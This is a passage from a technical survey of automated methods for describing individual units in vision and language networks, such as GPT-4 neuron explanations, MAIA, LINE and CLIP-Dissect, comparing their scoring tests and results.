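The second description is too broad and the third too narrow. Each leads to one mistake, but the broad one scores higher, and would score a perfect 1.00 without the bus stop example. Texts that activate the unit strongly are unlikely to contain many other uses of "stop", so a test on those texts alone favours broad descriptions. Bills and colleagues also scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, which should reveal more of the mistakes that broad descriptions cause.

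A stricter score measures what happens to GPT-2 XL's output when the predicted activations replace the real ones. Let *m(x)* be the model's probabilities for the next token at each position in text *x*, *s(x)* the predicted activations of unit *n*, and *μ* the unit's average activation. With *D* for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the ablation score is

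$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the average activation, as in Oikarinen and Weng's later version of this test for a ResNet-50. The ablation score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute.

### How well the descriptions scored

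Over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units, or roughly one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the high-scoring units were not very interesting. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 had to come up with possible counterexamples and revise its description based on the unit's activations on them.

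A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the unit has no short description. To separate the two, the team looked for weighted mixtures of a layer's units, called directions, that are easier to describe. They started from a random direction and repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it, then adjusted the weights so that its activations better fitted those predicted from the description. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single units. Some of this gain was inevitable, because the procedure tunes each direction to raise its score. Still, it shows that GPT-4 can write accurate descriptions when it has something simple to describe.

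In 2026, much of the work on language models describes such directions instead of whole units. The online collection Neuronpedia, for example, has descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, which GPT-4 wrote from each feature's top examples. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) instead splits each unit's weights into components that each favour a small set of words. This step doesn't require running the model on any text, although the language model that describes a component is also given texts that match it. When the component descriptions were combined into one per unit, they won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based on activating texts. The team also tested single components by generating 40 texts that fitted a description and 40 that did not, and checking whether the first group activated the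 unit more. Between 46% and 71% of the components passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% of sparse-autoencoder features. This is clear progress, but the test is not hard and many components still failed it.

### What came from the vision methods

MILAN anticipated the first half of the procedure of Bills and colleagues, but not the second.

| Part | MILAN | Bills and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
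| Exemplars | 15 images, masked to the active region | 20 texts, with an activation for every token |
| Writer | A captioner trained on descriptions of units | GPT-4, following a prompt |
| Choice of wording | Weighted PMI over 50 candidates | GPT-4's answer, with optional revision |
| Test | Similarity to human descriptions | Predicted against actual activations |

The mask and the token activations both show the writer which part of each exemplar matters. The methods differ most in the last row. Simulation predicts activations on other inputs, so it can show that a fluent and plausible description is wrong, which no step in MILAN can do.

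The resemblance in the first two rows does not prove that one method came from the other. Bills and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain units, and William Saunders with the first simulation and scoring method. None of MILAN's creators is among the ten authors or the people they thank. A link to another line of vision research is better documented, since two of the ten authors, Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had co-written a 2021 paper on units in CLIP that Bai and colleagues classify as manual inspection. They therefore had experience interpreting vision units by hand, but this does not establish where the idea of using GPT-4 came from.

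A third method from 2023 is closer to what the vision researchers did next. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC ("summarize and score"), in which a language model summarises the short phrases that most activate a unit and then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is the difference between the unit's average response to this text and to unrelated text, in standard deviations. SASC therefore creates inputs that should activate the unit and checks whether they do, instead of predicting activations token by token.

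The origins of the later vision methods are clearer. Oikarinen and Weng, who had created CLIP-Dissect, were among the developers of Describe-and-Dissect. Four of the seven people who developed MAIA had worked on MILAN, and their paper cites both MILAN and Bills and colleagues. Atkinson and Feucht present MAIA as an extension of the work on GPT-2. On MAIA's project page, however, the team names its own 2023 Automated Interpretability Agent as the starting point. That agent was a language model that ran text-based experiments on systems whose inner workings it could not see.

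The vision methods anticipated OpenAI's use of exemplars and free text, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI's method descended from MILAN. By contrast, Oikarinen and Weng adopted the simulation test from work on language models for their linear explanations.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect uses GPT-3.5 as its language model. Because GPT-3.5 works only with text, the method captions the exemplars with BLIP, an existing model that it uses without further training.

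1. Crop the most activating images around the active regions and add the crops to the probing set. The full images stay in the set, so a label can refer to a whole scene or to a detail.
2. Take the images with the highest average activation and caption each one with BLIP. Ask GPT-3.5 for five descriptions of what most of the captions have in common.
3. Generate ten images from each description with Stable Diffusion, run all 50 through the network, and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit.
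4. Choose the description whose images rank highest, taking into account how closely they resemble the exemplars.

To compare the candidates in step 4, Bai and colleagues take the five best-ranked images for each description and average the squares of their ranks. Squaring penalises a description whose images vary a lot in rank. Suppose one description has images at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and another has images at ranks 5 to 9. The first has the better average rank (6 against 7), but the second has the lower average square (51 against 86), so it scores better.

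The final score also depends on *E*, the average CLIP similarity between the generated images and the exemplars. For *N* candidates, where *R<sub>j</sub>* is the average square for candidate *j*, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}_j=\big(N-\mathrm{Rank}(R_j)\big)\cdot E_j$$

With five candidates and ranks counted from 1, the first factor is 4 for the best candidate and 3 for the runner-up. The runner-up can win only if its images are more than a third closer to the exemplars, so the activations usually determine which candidate wins.

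In the team's crowd study, workers chose a Describe-and-Dissect label as the best explanation more than twice as often as one from the strongest competing method. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most crowd studies compare a label only with a unit's top images. They can show that the label fits those images, but not that other images fitting the label would activate the unit. Step 3 does test this, but with only ten images per label, all from the same generator.

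Describing one unit takes only a set of captions, one request to GPT-3.5 and 50 generated images, but a layer of 2,048 units requires about 100,000 images. Users can skip image generation to save time, but no other step checks the description against new activations.

### MAIA

Describe-and-Dissect runs the same steps for every unit. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) let a language model choose the experiments. Their system, MAIA, is an agent: a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools and using the results to decide what to do next. The model, GPT-4V, is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It writes short Python programs that can do the following:

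- Measure the unit's activation on any image and highlight the active region.
- Retrieve the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most.
- Generate an image from a text with Stable Diffusion.
- Edit an existing image according to an instruction, using a model called Instruct-Pix2Pix.
- Ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions or summarise what several images share.

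The fresh copy has no record of the earlier experiments, so the agent's current hypothesis cannot influence its report. MAIA often begins with the exemplars, forms a hypothesis and then generates images to test it. If a unit's exemplars show pets in bow ties, for instance, MAIA can generate a child in a bow tie. It can also add antelope horns to a photograph of a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in any collection of real photographs.

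Rott Shaham and colleagues tested labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts on units from three networks: ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image encoder. They used 100 units from each network, and the experts labelled a quarter of these with the same tools as MAIA. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images, so a unit with all three labels had a pool of 42 prompts. A separate copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least, and DALL-E 3 generated the images.

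Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one method's label mentions only trains. If another method found the response to dogs, its prompts will be in the pool, and the selector may pick an image of a dog as one that should not activate the unit. The unit's strong response will then count against the label "trains". The test will not expose the omission if every method missed the dogs.

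MAIA's labels produced higher activations than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as high as the experts' labels. The team also built synthetic units from a concept detector, so that the correct description was known. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these units to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to the human ones. MAIA runs experiments and also uses a much stronger model than MILAN, so its advantage over MILAN could come from either or both. The comparison with experts is more informative, because they had the same tools as MAIA.

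MAIA still needed human supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. Later users have changed the model and the interface more than the basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces an agent that can reuse variables from earlier experiments and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts in at most 25 rounds each. The prompt recommends only one to three generated or edited images per round, which keeps the cost down but does little to address small samples.

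### LINE

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) keeps the repeated experiments but removes most of the agent's freedom. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, only proposes the next concept, based on a list of earlier concepts and their scores. The team adapted this idea from a method that improves image captions through repeated feedback.

1. Measure the unit's response to 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Put the five best class names on the scoreboard, together with five random ones.
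2. Generate five images for each name with Stable Diffusion XL, and record the unit's average activation on them as the score.
3. Show the scoreboard to the language model and ask for a new concept. Generate five images of it and add its score to the board.
4. Repeat step 3 ten times. Then ask for a broader concept that covers the top three, and score it in the same way.
5. Return the concept with the highest score.

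For one unit, the initial names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting", so LINE kept "weightlifting".

On average, the best label was new for 25% of units and was one of the ten class names LINE started with for the other 75%. This is partly because most of the tested networks were trained on ImageNet or similar photographs and the units came from late layers. In a 20-round run, scores rose quickly until round 5 or 6, then more slowly until about round 15.

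The team compared LINE with three other methods, including INVERT, which searches for combinations of labelled concepts that best match a unit. The first test, CoSy, generates images from each label, and its AUC score is the probability that one of these images activates the unit more than a control image does. The second is Oikarinen and Weng's simulation test on real photographs, with SigLIP as the simulator. The table averages the results over four convolutional networks, with 100 units from each. It leaves out two transformers because a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code affected that method's results on them.

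| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | .95 | .056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | .89 | .032 |
| INVERT | .84 | .033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .83 | .058 |

LINE is well ahead on generated images, but Describe-and-Dissect matches it on the correlation test. LINE's overall lead in correlation therefore depends on the two transformers. Its labels did worse than Describe-and-Dissect's on both networks trained on Places365, perhaps because LINE starts with object names and these networks classify scenes. All the correlations are also very small. A correlation of .056 means that a label accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in a unit's activation.

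Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC has faults of its own. LINE also had an advantage in this comparison because it searched for labels with the same image generator that CoSy used to test them. When the team replaced LINE's generator with another, FLUX, LINE's AUC fell but stayed above the other methods', so some of its lead on CoSy came from sharing a generator. The correlation on photographs was about the same with either generator.

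Describing each unit takes up to 105 images, five for each of up to 21 concepts, which is about twice as many as Describe-and-Dissect. Generating them takes 88% of the computing time. Users can reduce this by reusing the images of class names for other units or by switching to a smaller generator. Scoring the winning concept again on fresh images would give a more reliable result, because with only five images per concept, the highest of 21 averages is likely to be inflated by chance.

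### Neurons in the monkey visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar procedure to neurons in macaque monkeys. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. Rott Shaham is a co-author, and the paper cites MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect.

A laboratory cannot show a monkey a million images, so the team used digital twins, networks trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and, for each neuron, took the 15 images with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each image, then summarised the captions into a description of what excites or suppresses the neuron. The team had Gemini compare captions rather than the images themselves because such models are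 poor at comparing many images at once.

To test a description, they had Gemini write 15 prompts and generated an image from each with Imagen 4.0. They then rotated, shifted and resized the images to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. As a baseline, they did the same with random photographs. The table shows how many neurons reached the top or bottom 5% of their predicted responses to natural images.

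| Area and test | Images from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The comparison may be uneven. The paper describes the first column as the share of neurons whose best generated image passed the threshold. The baseline cannot be a best-of-15 figure, because the best of 15 random photographs would reach the top 5% for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>) even without rotation or resizing. The descriptions still clearly carry information. In V4, the best generated image reached the top 1% for 84.4% of neurons, compared with about 14% expected for the best of 15 random photographs.

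The tests also ran only on the digital twins, not on the animals. The V4 twin's predictions come from a layer of ResNet-50, an artificial vision network, so each V4 "neuron" in the study is a weighted mixture of that network's units. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4, so the 96.1% amounts to about half of all the V4 neurons they recorded. They warn that ImageNet influenced nearly every stage, including the twin, the captions and the generated images, so the results may not hold for other kinds of picture.

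Unlike MAIA and LINE, this method never revises its descriptions. Its most useful result for the study of artificial networks may be the V1 descriptions, which mention edge orientation and the spacing of fine detail. Decades of experiments had already established that V1 neurons respond to these features, but the team did not give the model this information.

### What generated images can and cannot settle

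A fixed set of exemplars cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together in it. For example, if every exemplar for a unit shows a dog in a bow tie, then "dog", "bow tie" and "dog in a bow tie" all fit. A user can test these descriptions by generating images of the missing combinations. If the unit's activation is 9 for a dog with a bow tie, 8 for a child with one, 1 for a dog without one and 0 for a child without one, the unit responds mainly to the bow tie.

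New images can also show a concept that the probing set lacks, such as the herons that CLIP-Dissect named from photographs of dolphins. Editing an existing image gives an even more direct comparison, because most of the image stays the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, and the activations of the units with those labels fell almost to zero.

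Such a search can miss part of what a unit responds to. LINE looks for the highest activation, so if a unit responds to both trains and dogs, the search may focus on trains and never test dogs. The exemplars would often show both. This is a good reason to inspect the exemplars first and keep the runners-up on the scoreboard, as LINE does.

The image generator introduces its own errors. If it cannot draw the concept, a correct label looks wrong. LINE had this problem with abstract phrases such as "weighted axis", and Lad and colleagues had to rotate their images because the generator could not reliably produce an edge at a neuron's preferred angle. The generator can also make a wrong label look correct, which is harder to notice. For example, a generator prompted with "bow tie" may also draw a suit, and if the unit responds to suits, the label will pass. Editing an image can fail too, as in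 some of LINE's tests, where the editing model did not remove the object or left visible traces, so the change in activation was hard to interpret.

The style of the generated images also matters. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended towards photographic images, while Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX produced more stylised ones. A unit sensitive to lighting or texture may respond to these differences instead of the concept. Specialised fields such as medical imaging may have no adequate generator.

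The simplest precaution is to look at the generated images, which is easy with Describe-and-Dissect and LINE because both use only a few per concept. For a label that matters, it is worth the extra work to test with a second generator and real photographs too, since these are unlikely to share all of the first generator's biases.

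## Comparing free-text labels with segmentation-based labels

To compare free-text labels with the older ones that network dissection takes from pixel annotations, one first has to decide what it means for two labels to agree. Testing labels on new images can show whether a label predicts a unit's activations, but not how the two kinds of label relate.

### Three kinds of agreement

Two labels can be the same word, have similar meanings, or pick out the same images or pixels. Some label pairs that Oikarinen and Weng printed side by side show how much two labels can differ in one of these respects while agreeing in another. The first three units below are in the last block of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, and unit 90 is in the first block of an ImageNet ResNet-50.

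| Unit | Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| 285 | "attic" | "attic" |
| 453 | "car" | "chevrolet" |
| 483 | "water" | "kayaking" |
| 90 | "veined" | "snorkeling" |

Only the attic labels match word for word. "Car" and "chevrolet" are close in meaning, but they apply to quite different sets of images. If 20 of the 200 car photographs in a probing set show Chevrolets, the two sets have an IoU of 20/200, or 0.10. The labels also lead to different predictions for a photograph of a Ford. CLIP-Dissect's word list also contains "car", so the method scored the narrower word higher. This may be because SoftWPMI penalizes words that suit many units in the layer.

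"Water" and "kayaking" often go together, but neither is a kind of the other. The labels probably differ because network dissection compares the unit's active pixels with pixels marked as water, while CLIP-Dissect matches a word to the whole photograph, including the boat and the person in it. An annotator would struggle to outline kayaking, though they could outline water or a kayak.

The labels for unit 90 have nothing obvious in common, and both may be wrong, since MILAN's label suggests that the unit detects colour. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that a label is right, because both can make the same mistake.

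### Naming the output units of a scene classifier

The closest thing to a fair comparison between network dissection and CLIP-Dissect uses the output layer of the same ResNet-18, where the correct label for each unit is the name of a scene. Oikarinen and Weng gave both methods Broden's images and list of concepts, then measured accuracy on the 267 of the 365 output units whose class name is on that list.

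| Method | Correct names | Similarity to class name (mpnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 43.82% | .670 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58.05% | .702 |

CLIP-Dissect named 155 units correctly, and network dissection named 117. Both used the same images and vocabulary, so the difference must come from their scoring rules and their sources of information about the images. Network dissection used human annotations, while CLIP-Dissect used only CLIP's scores for how well each word fits each image.

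Oikarinen and Weng argue that the task favours network dissection because Broden overlaps heavily with the scenes in Places365. The vocabulary does favour it, but the task also removes network dissection's main advantage. An output unit has one value per image and no activation map, so its mask can only cover the whole image or none of it. The result therefore doesn't show which method is better for a convolutional unit that fires on one part of an image.

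The similarity scores differ much less than the accuracies, which suggests that network dissection's wrong labels were closer to the correct names than CLIP-Dissect's. If a correct name scores 1 and the averages cover the same 267 units, network dissection's wrong labels had an average similarity of about .41 to the class name, compared with .29 for CLIP-Dissect's. If the averages cover all 365 units, which the paper leaves unclear, the figures are .51 and .48.

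The test compares each method with the class names, so it gives little information about how often the two methods agree with each other. Of the 267 units, CLIP-Dissect was right on 155 and the other method on 117, so both must be right on at least 5. They must also disagree on at least 38, because CLIP-Dissect was right on 38 more units. The two methods could therefore have given the same label to anywhere between 2% and 86% of the units.

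### Why MILAN wins one comparison and not the other

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that MILAN scores clearly higher than network dissection when labels are compared with what people write about a unit's exemplars. The two methods are about level when the labels of ImageNet's output units are compared with the units' class names. The table gives both results, with ranges over four networks in the first row. Scores are comparable only within a row because the scales differ.

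| Standard | Compositional explanations | Network dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions (BERTScore) | .01–.03 | .21–.25 | .31–.38 | |
| Class names (mpnet) | | .295 | .279 | .526 |
| Class names (CLIP's text encoder) | | .693 | .708 | .790 |

Network dissection scores slightly higher than MILAN on class names when measured with mpnet, but slightly lower when measured with CLIP's text encoder. The difference is too small to rank them. CLIP-Dissect scores well above both on either measure.

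Much of this pattern arises because the standards require different kinds of answer. People who look at 15 masked regions write short, general phrases, and MILAN was trained on thousands of these. For a unit that responds to sea lions, "animals in water" would summarize the exemplars well and might closely match a human description, but it is very different from the class name. MILAN was also trained only on units in hidden layers, so its training data included no output units.

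Network dissection has to choose its labels from Broden, which lacks ImageNet's class names, so it can't give the exact answer for most output units. A general noun such as "dog" is still fairly close to the name of a breed. A single noun matches human descriptions less well, because people often mention several things or describe how something looks. Human descriptions are also a flawed standard, since Bai and colleagues got a better score by calling every unit "depictions".

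The two studies also used different versions of network dissection, so it is risky to combine their results into one ranking. The comparison with human descriptions used the later version with segmentation models, and Oikarinen and Weng used the original one with Broden.

Compositional explanations score close to zero partly because of their vocabulary. The MILAN paper notes that they took their concepts from a fixed dataset, while network dissection had several segmentation models to draw on. The form of the labels probably matters as well. BERTScore averages over all the words in a label, so if a person labels a unit "water" and the formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the words "OR", "NOT" and "blue" all lower the score. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the formula describes the unit correctly.

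CLIP-Dissect's lead on class names may come more from its free choice of words and images than from its scoring rule. It scored .526 with ImageNet photographs and 20,000 common words. Switching to Broden's vocabulary lowers the score by .106, and switching to Broden's images lowers it by .131. If the two losses added up, CLIP-Dissect would score .289 with both, close to network dissection's .295. The losses may well overlap, so CLIP-Dissect might keep part of its lead, but Oikarinen and Weng do not report a score with both changes for ImageNet. On the scene classifier, where they matched the words and images, CLIP-Dissect's lead in similarity was only .03.

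### Predicting a class from one hidden unit's label

Output units are a small and unusual part of a network, so Oikarinen and Weng added a per-image test for the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

1. Record the class *c* that the network predicts, along with the activation *a<sub>j</sub>* of every unit in the last hidden layer.
2. Find the unit that contributes most to that class. With *W<sub>c,j</sub>* as the weight from unit *j* to class *c*, this is

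$$k=\arg\max_j\; W_{c,j}\,a_j$$

3. Take the label of unit *k* from the method under test.
4. Guess the class whose name is most similar to that label, averaging the similarities from mpnet and from CLIP's text encoder.

For example, a unit with activation 2 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.6, while a unit with activation 1 and weight 0.9 contributes 0.9. The test therefore uses the second unit's label, even though the first unit is more active.

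The guess was right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with network dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. All three sets of labels therefore carry some information about the class, and CLIP-Dissect's carry the most.

This test again favours specific labels. Each label maps to one class name, so if a method calls 50 units "dog", those units can produce at most one of ImageNet's 118 breeds. An accurate label can also lead to a wrong guess. If snow is the strongest evidence for a ski class, the label "snow" may be closer to "snowplow" than to the ski class's name. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the most important unit often has a different role from the class, so nobody knows what score a perfect set of labels would get, and the order of the methods is more informative than their percentages.

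The three methods also ranked in the same order on a ResNet-50 in the simulation test used for linear explanations. MILAN does not clearly beat network dissection in any comparison that uses a standard other than people's impressions of the exemplars.

The student project *Visualizing Intermediate Neurons of Convolutional Neural Networks via CLIP-Dissect* (Battikha, Luo and Pandya, 2024) went further into the hidden layers. It checked CLIP-Dissect on intermediate units against ground-truth labels before using it to analyse networks such as ResNet-50. Hidden units, unlike output units, have no class names, so their ground-truth labels have to come from some form of annotation, and a description can agree with the annotation without being a correct account of the unit. The project's more lasting contribution is probably its website, where users can search a network's units for a concept and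 look at the matching Broden images.

### Keeping IoU and replacing the masks

CLIP-Dissect differs from network dissection in its vocabulary, its source of information and its scoring rule. Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations, by La Rosa and Gilpin, changes less. It still chooses logical formulas by IoU, but it gets its masks from a segmenter that accepts any list of words.

1. Write a concept set and divide it into subsets by level of detail, for example whole objects in one subset and their parts in another.
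2. For each subset, have the segmenter assign one of its concepts to every pixel of every probing image. Turn the result into a separate mask for each concept.
3. Divide the unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, using a clustering method called K-means. Mark the pixels that fall into each range.
4. For each range, use beam search to find the formula of up to three concepts whose mask has the highest IoU with the marked pixels.

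The subsets are necessary because the segmenter must pick a single concept for each pixel. If "cat" and "animal" were in the same subset, the segmenter could give each pixel of a cat only one of the two labels, although both are correct. In separate subsets, each concept gets its own mask, and the search can use whichever fits the unit better. After reading the formulas, the user can add missing concepts and run the affected subsets again.

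For the main test, La Rosa and Gilpin labelled all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. They probed the units with images from ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with human pixel labels for 150 concepts. They then compared the human-made masks with masks from two segmenters. The closed segmenter can label only the concepts in its training data, as in the 2020 version of network dissection. The open one, CAT-Seg, received ADE20K's list of concepts. The table shows the mean IoU.

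| Activation range | Human masks | Closed segmenter | Open segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | .219 | .215 | .212 |
| 2 | .132 | .130 | .130 |
| 3 | .102 | .106 | .105 |
| 4 | .083 | .090 | .090 |
| 5 (strongest) | .070 | .065 | .079 |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the formulas are no worse when a model supplies the masks. Results were similar on samples of 50 units from two other scene classifiers. However, each score measures overlap with the method's own masks. The formula from human masks has an IoU of .070 with the human masks, and the formula from the open segmenter, CAT-Seg, has an IoU of .079 with CAT-Seg's masks. A segmenter is itself a vision network, and its mistakes may resemble those of the network under study, which would raise the score without making the formula more accurate. Scoring CAT-Seg's formulas on the human masks would show whether this happened, but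 the published comparison doesn't include that test.

### A classifier without pixel labels

An open segmenter should be most useful where nobody has annotated suitable images. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 that classifies birds by species. Their concept set, refined over several rounds, covered species, colours, body parts and features such as "curved bird's bill". For the version with human-annotated masks, they had to use ADE20K's photographs of ordinary scenes instead of bird photographs.

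Two further measures help explain the results. If *A* is the set of active pixels and *L* the set of pixels that the formula covers, then

$$\text{activation coverage}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|A|},\qquad \text{detection accuracy}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|L|}$$

Coverage is the share of the unit's activity that falls inside the formula's mask, and detection accuracy is the share of the mask on which the unit is active. The results are for the strongest activations.

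| Masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, on ADE20K scenes | .052 | .144 | .100 |
| Closed segmenter, on birds | .029 | .674 | .033 |
| Open segmenter, on birds | .077 | .188 | .131 |

The closed segmenter's formulas cover two-thirds of the units' activity, but the units are active on only about 3% of the pixels that the formulas cover. One would expect this from a label like "bird", which includes nearly everything a bird unit responds to, along with much that it doesn't. With the human masks, some of the best-matching labels were "pool table" and "car", which have nothing to do with telling birds apart. Such labels can appear because a unit always has some highest activations, even on images that contain nothing it learned to detect.

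La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5, and kept 97 of the responses. Participants rated how many of the concepts in a formula appeared in the active regions (aligned), had the right level of detail (precise) and helped with the network's task (relevant).

| Masks | Scenes: aligned | Precise | Relevant | Birds: aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
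| Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Closed segmenter | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open segmenter | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, the ratings of human masks and the open segmenter did not differ significantly. For the bird classifier, the open segmenter had by far the highest relevance ratings, partly because its concept set came from a list of features that distinguish bird species. The closed segmenter had the highest alignment score, because the label "bird" is correct for any photograph of a bird. Each method was rated on a different set of only 20 units per network, so small differences in the table could reflect the choice of units.

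### How often labels match in hidden layers

La Rosa and Gilpin come closest to measuring agreement unit by unit. They compared the formulas from human masks with those from the open segmenter for the same hidden units of the scene classifier, and counted the concepts they shared. From the weakest range to the strongest, the overlap was 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56%.

The high figures for weak activations mean little. La Rosa and Gilpin note that in the weakest ranges, where activations don't match any concept, the search often returns much the same formula for every unit. In the strongest range, which most labelling methods describe, almost half the concepts differ, even though the vocabulary, images and scoring rule are the same and only the source of the masks changes.

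Many of the differences are smaller than they look. For one unit, human masks gave "CD player" and the open segmenter gave "video player", probably for the same kind of device. La Rosa and Gilpin sorted the mismatched concepts by using WordNet to find pairs that fall under a common, reasonably specific term, and by checking how often the two concepts appear together in the images that fit the formula.

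| Relation between the mismatched concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| They fall under a common term in WordNet | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They appear together in more than 50% of the images | 17% |
| They rarely or never appear together | 19% |

These shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% left over from the first count, so the two counts must differ in some detail. Counting similar meanings as agreement adds only a few points to the 56% that match by name, and counting concepts that usually appear in the same images adds about 25 more. Roughly a fifth of the concepts match in none of these ways.

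Appearing in the same images is a weak form of agreement between labels. "Traffic light" and "road" appear together in most street photographs, but a unit that detects one is very different from a unit that detects the other. For a method that uses location, checking whether the two concepts cover the same pixels is more useful, and traffic lights and roads cover different ones.

Both sets of labels in this study come from masks. No published study appears to report how often CLIP-Dissect or MILAN gives a hidden unit the same label as network dissection. La Rosa and Gilpin excluded such methods because the methods have different goals and there is no established way to compare them. A basic comparison would not be difficult, since CLIP-Dissect can use Broden's images and concepts. Researchers could label one hidden layer with network dissection and CLIP-Dissect, count the identical labels,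 and measure how much the other pairs overlap in meaning and in the pixels they cover.

### Choosing a kind of label

Segmentation-based labels are better when the location of the activity matters and the concept is likely to be in the labelled dataset. Both are often true in early layers, where Broden's colour and texture labels are useful and CLIP-Dissect sometimes names an object that only matches in colour. Oikarinen and Weng themselves judged that network dissection handles simple patterns well but does poorly on concepts missing from its dataset. Network dissection also produces an explicit overlap score, which makes it easier to compare several networks under the same conditions.

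CLIP-Dissect is better suited to late layers, where units respond to specific things that a general concept list may lack, and to units without an activation map. It is also a sensible first step when it is unclear which words would describe a network's units, because it can test 20,000 words in a few minutes. MILAN's phrases can help when a unit responds to a visual property that has no single name, but the comparisons give little reason to use MILAN alone.

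Open-vocabulary segmentation lies between the two. It suits convolutional units in a specialised classifier if the user already knows which concepts matter. It can't search a large dictionary, because the segmenter must store a score for every concept at every pixel. At four bytes per score, a 500-by-500-pixel image and 10,000 concepts would take 10 gigabytes. The method is also still weak on patterns, since segmenters mostly learn to recognise objects and other tangible things.

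An incomplete concept list causes more trouble with segmenters than with human masks, because most of these segmenters must assign every pixel one of the listed concepts, while people can leave a pixel unlabelled. On Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object classes, formulas from human masks had a mean IoU of .077 for the strongest activations, compared with .051 for those from CAT-Seg. Adding "background" or "other" to the list can help, depending on how the segmenter was trained.

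The results also depend on the segmenter. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five and found that none was consistently best, but on the bird classifier the IoU for the strongest activations ranged from .042 to .077. CAT-Seg scored highest, which is unsurprising because they had refined the concept set for it. A user who switches segmenters will therefore probably need to revise the concept set.

An odd formula can result from a gap in the concept list. Comparing the unit's active regions with the list can reveal the gap. For instance, unit 1 of the scene classifier had a formula based on "trade name" or "brand name", with an IoU of .093. The images showed shops and shop windows, which ADE20K's list doesn't include. After La Rosa and Gilpin added them, the new concepts appeared in the formula and the IoU rose. Adding a concept to the list doesn't force it into the formula, because the search only includes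 concepts that improve the overlap.

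## Measuring whether a description is correct

The usual way to check a description is to show people the unit's exemplars and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and Weng ran such a study on CLIP-Dissect after publishing the method. They took 200 random units from each of five layers in two networks, or every unit if a layer had fewer than 200. Three crowd workers rated how well each label fit the unit's top ten images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

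| Network | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

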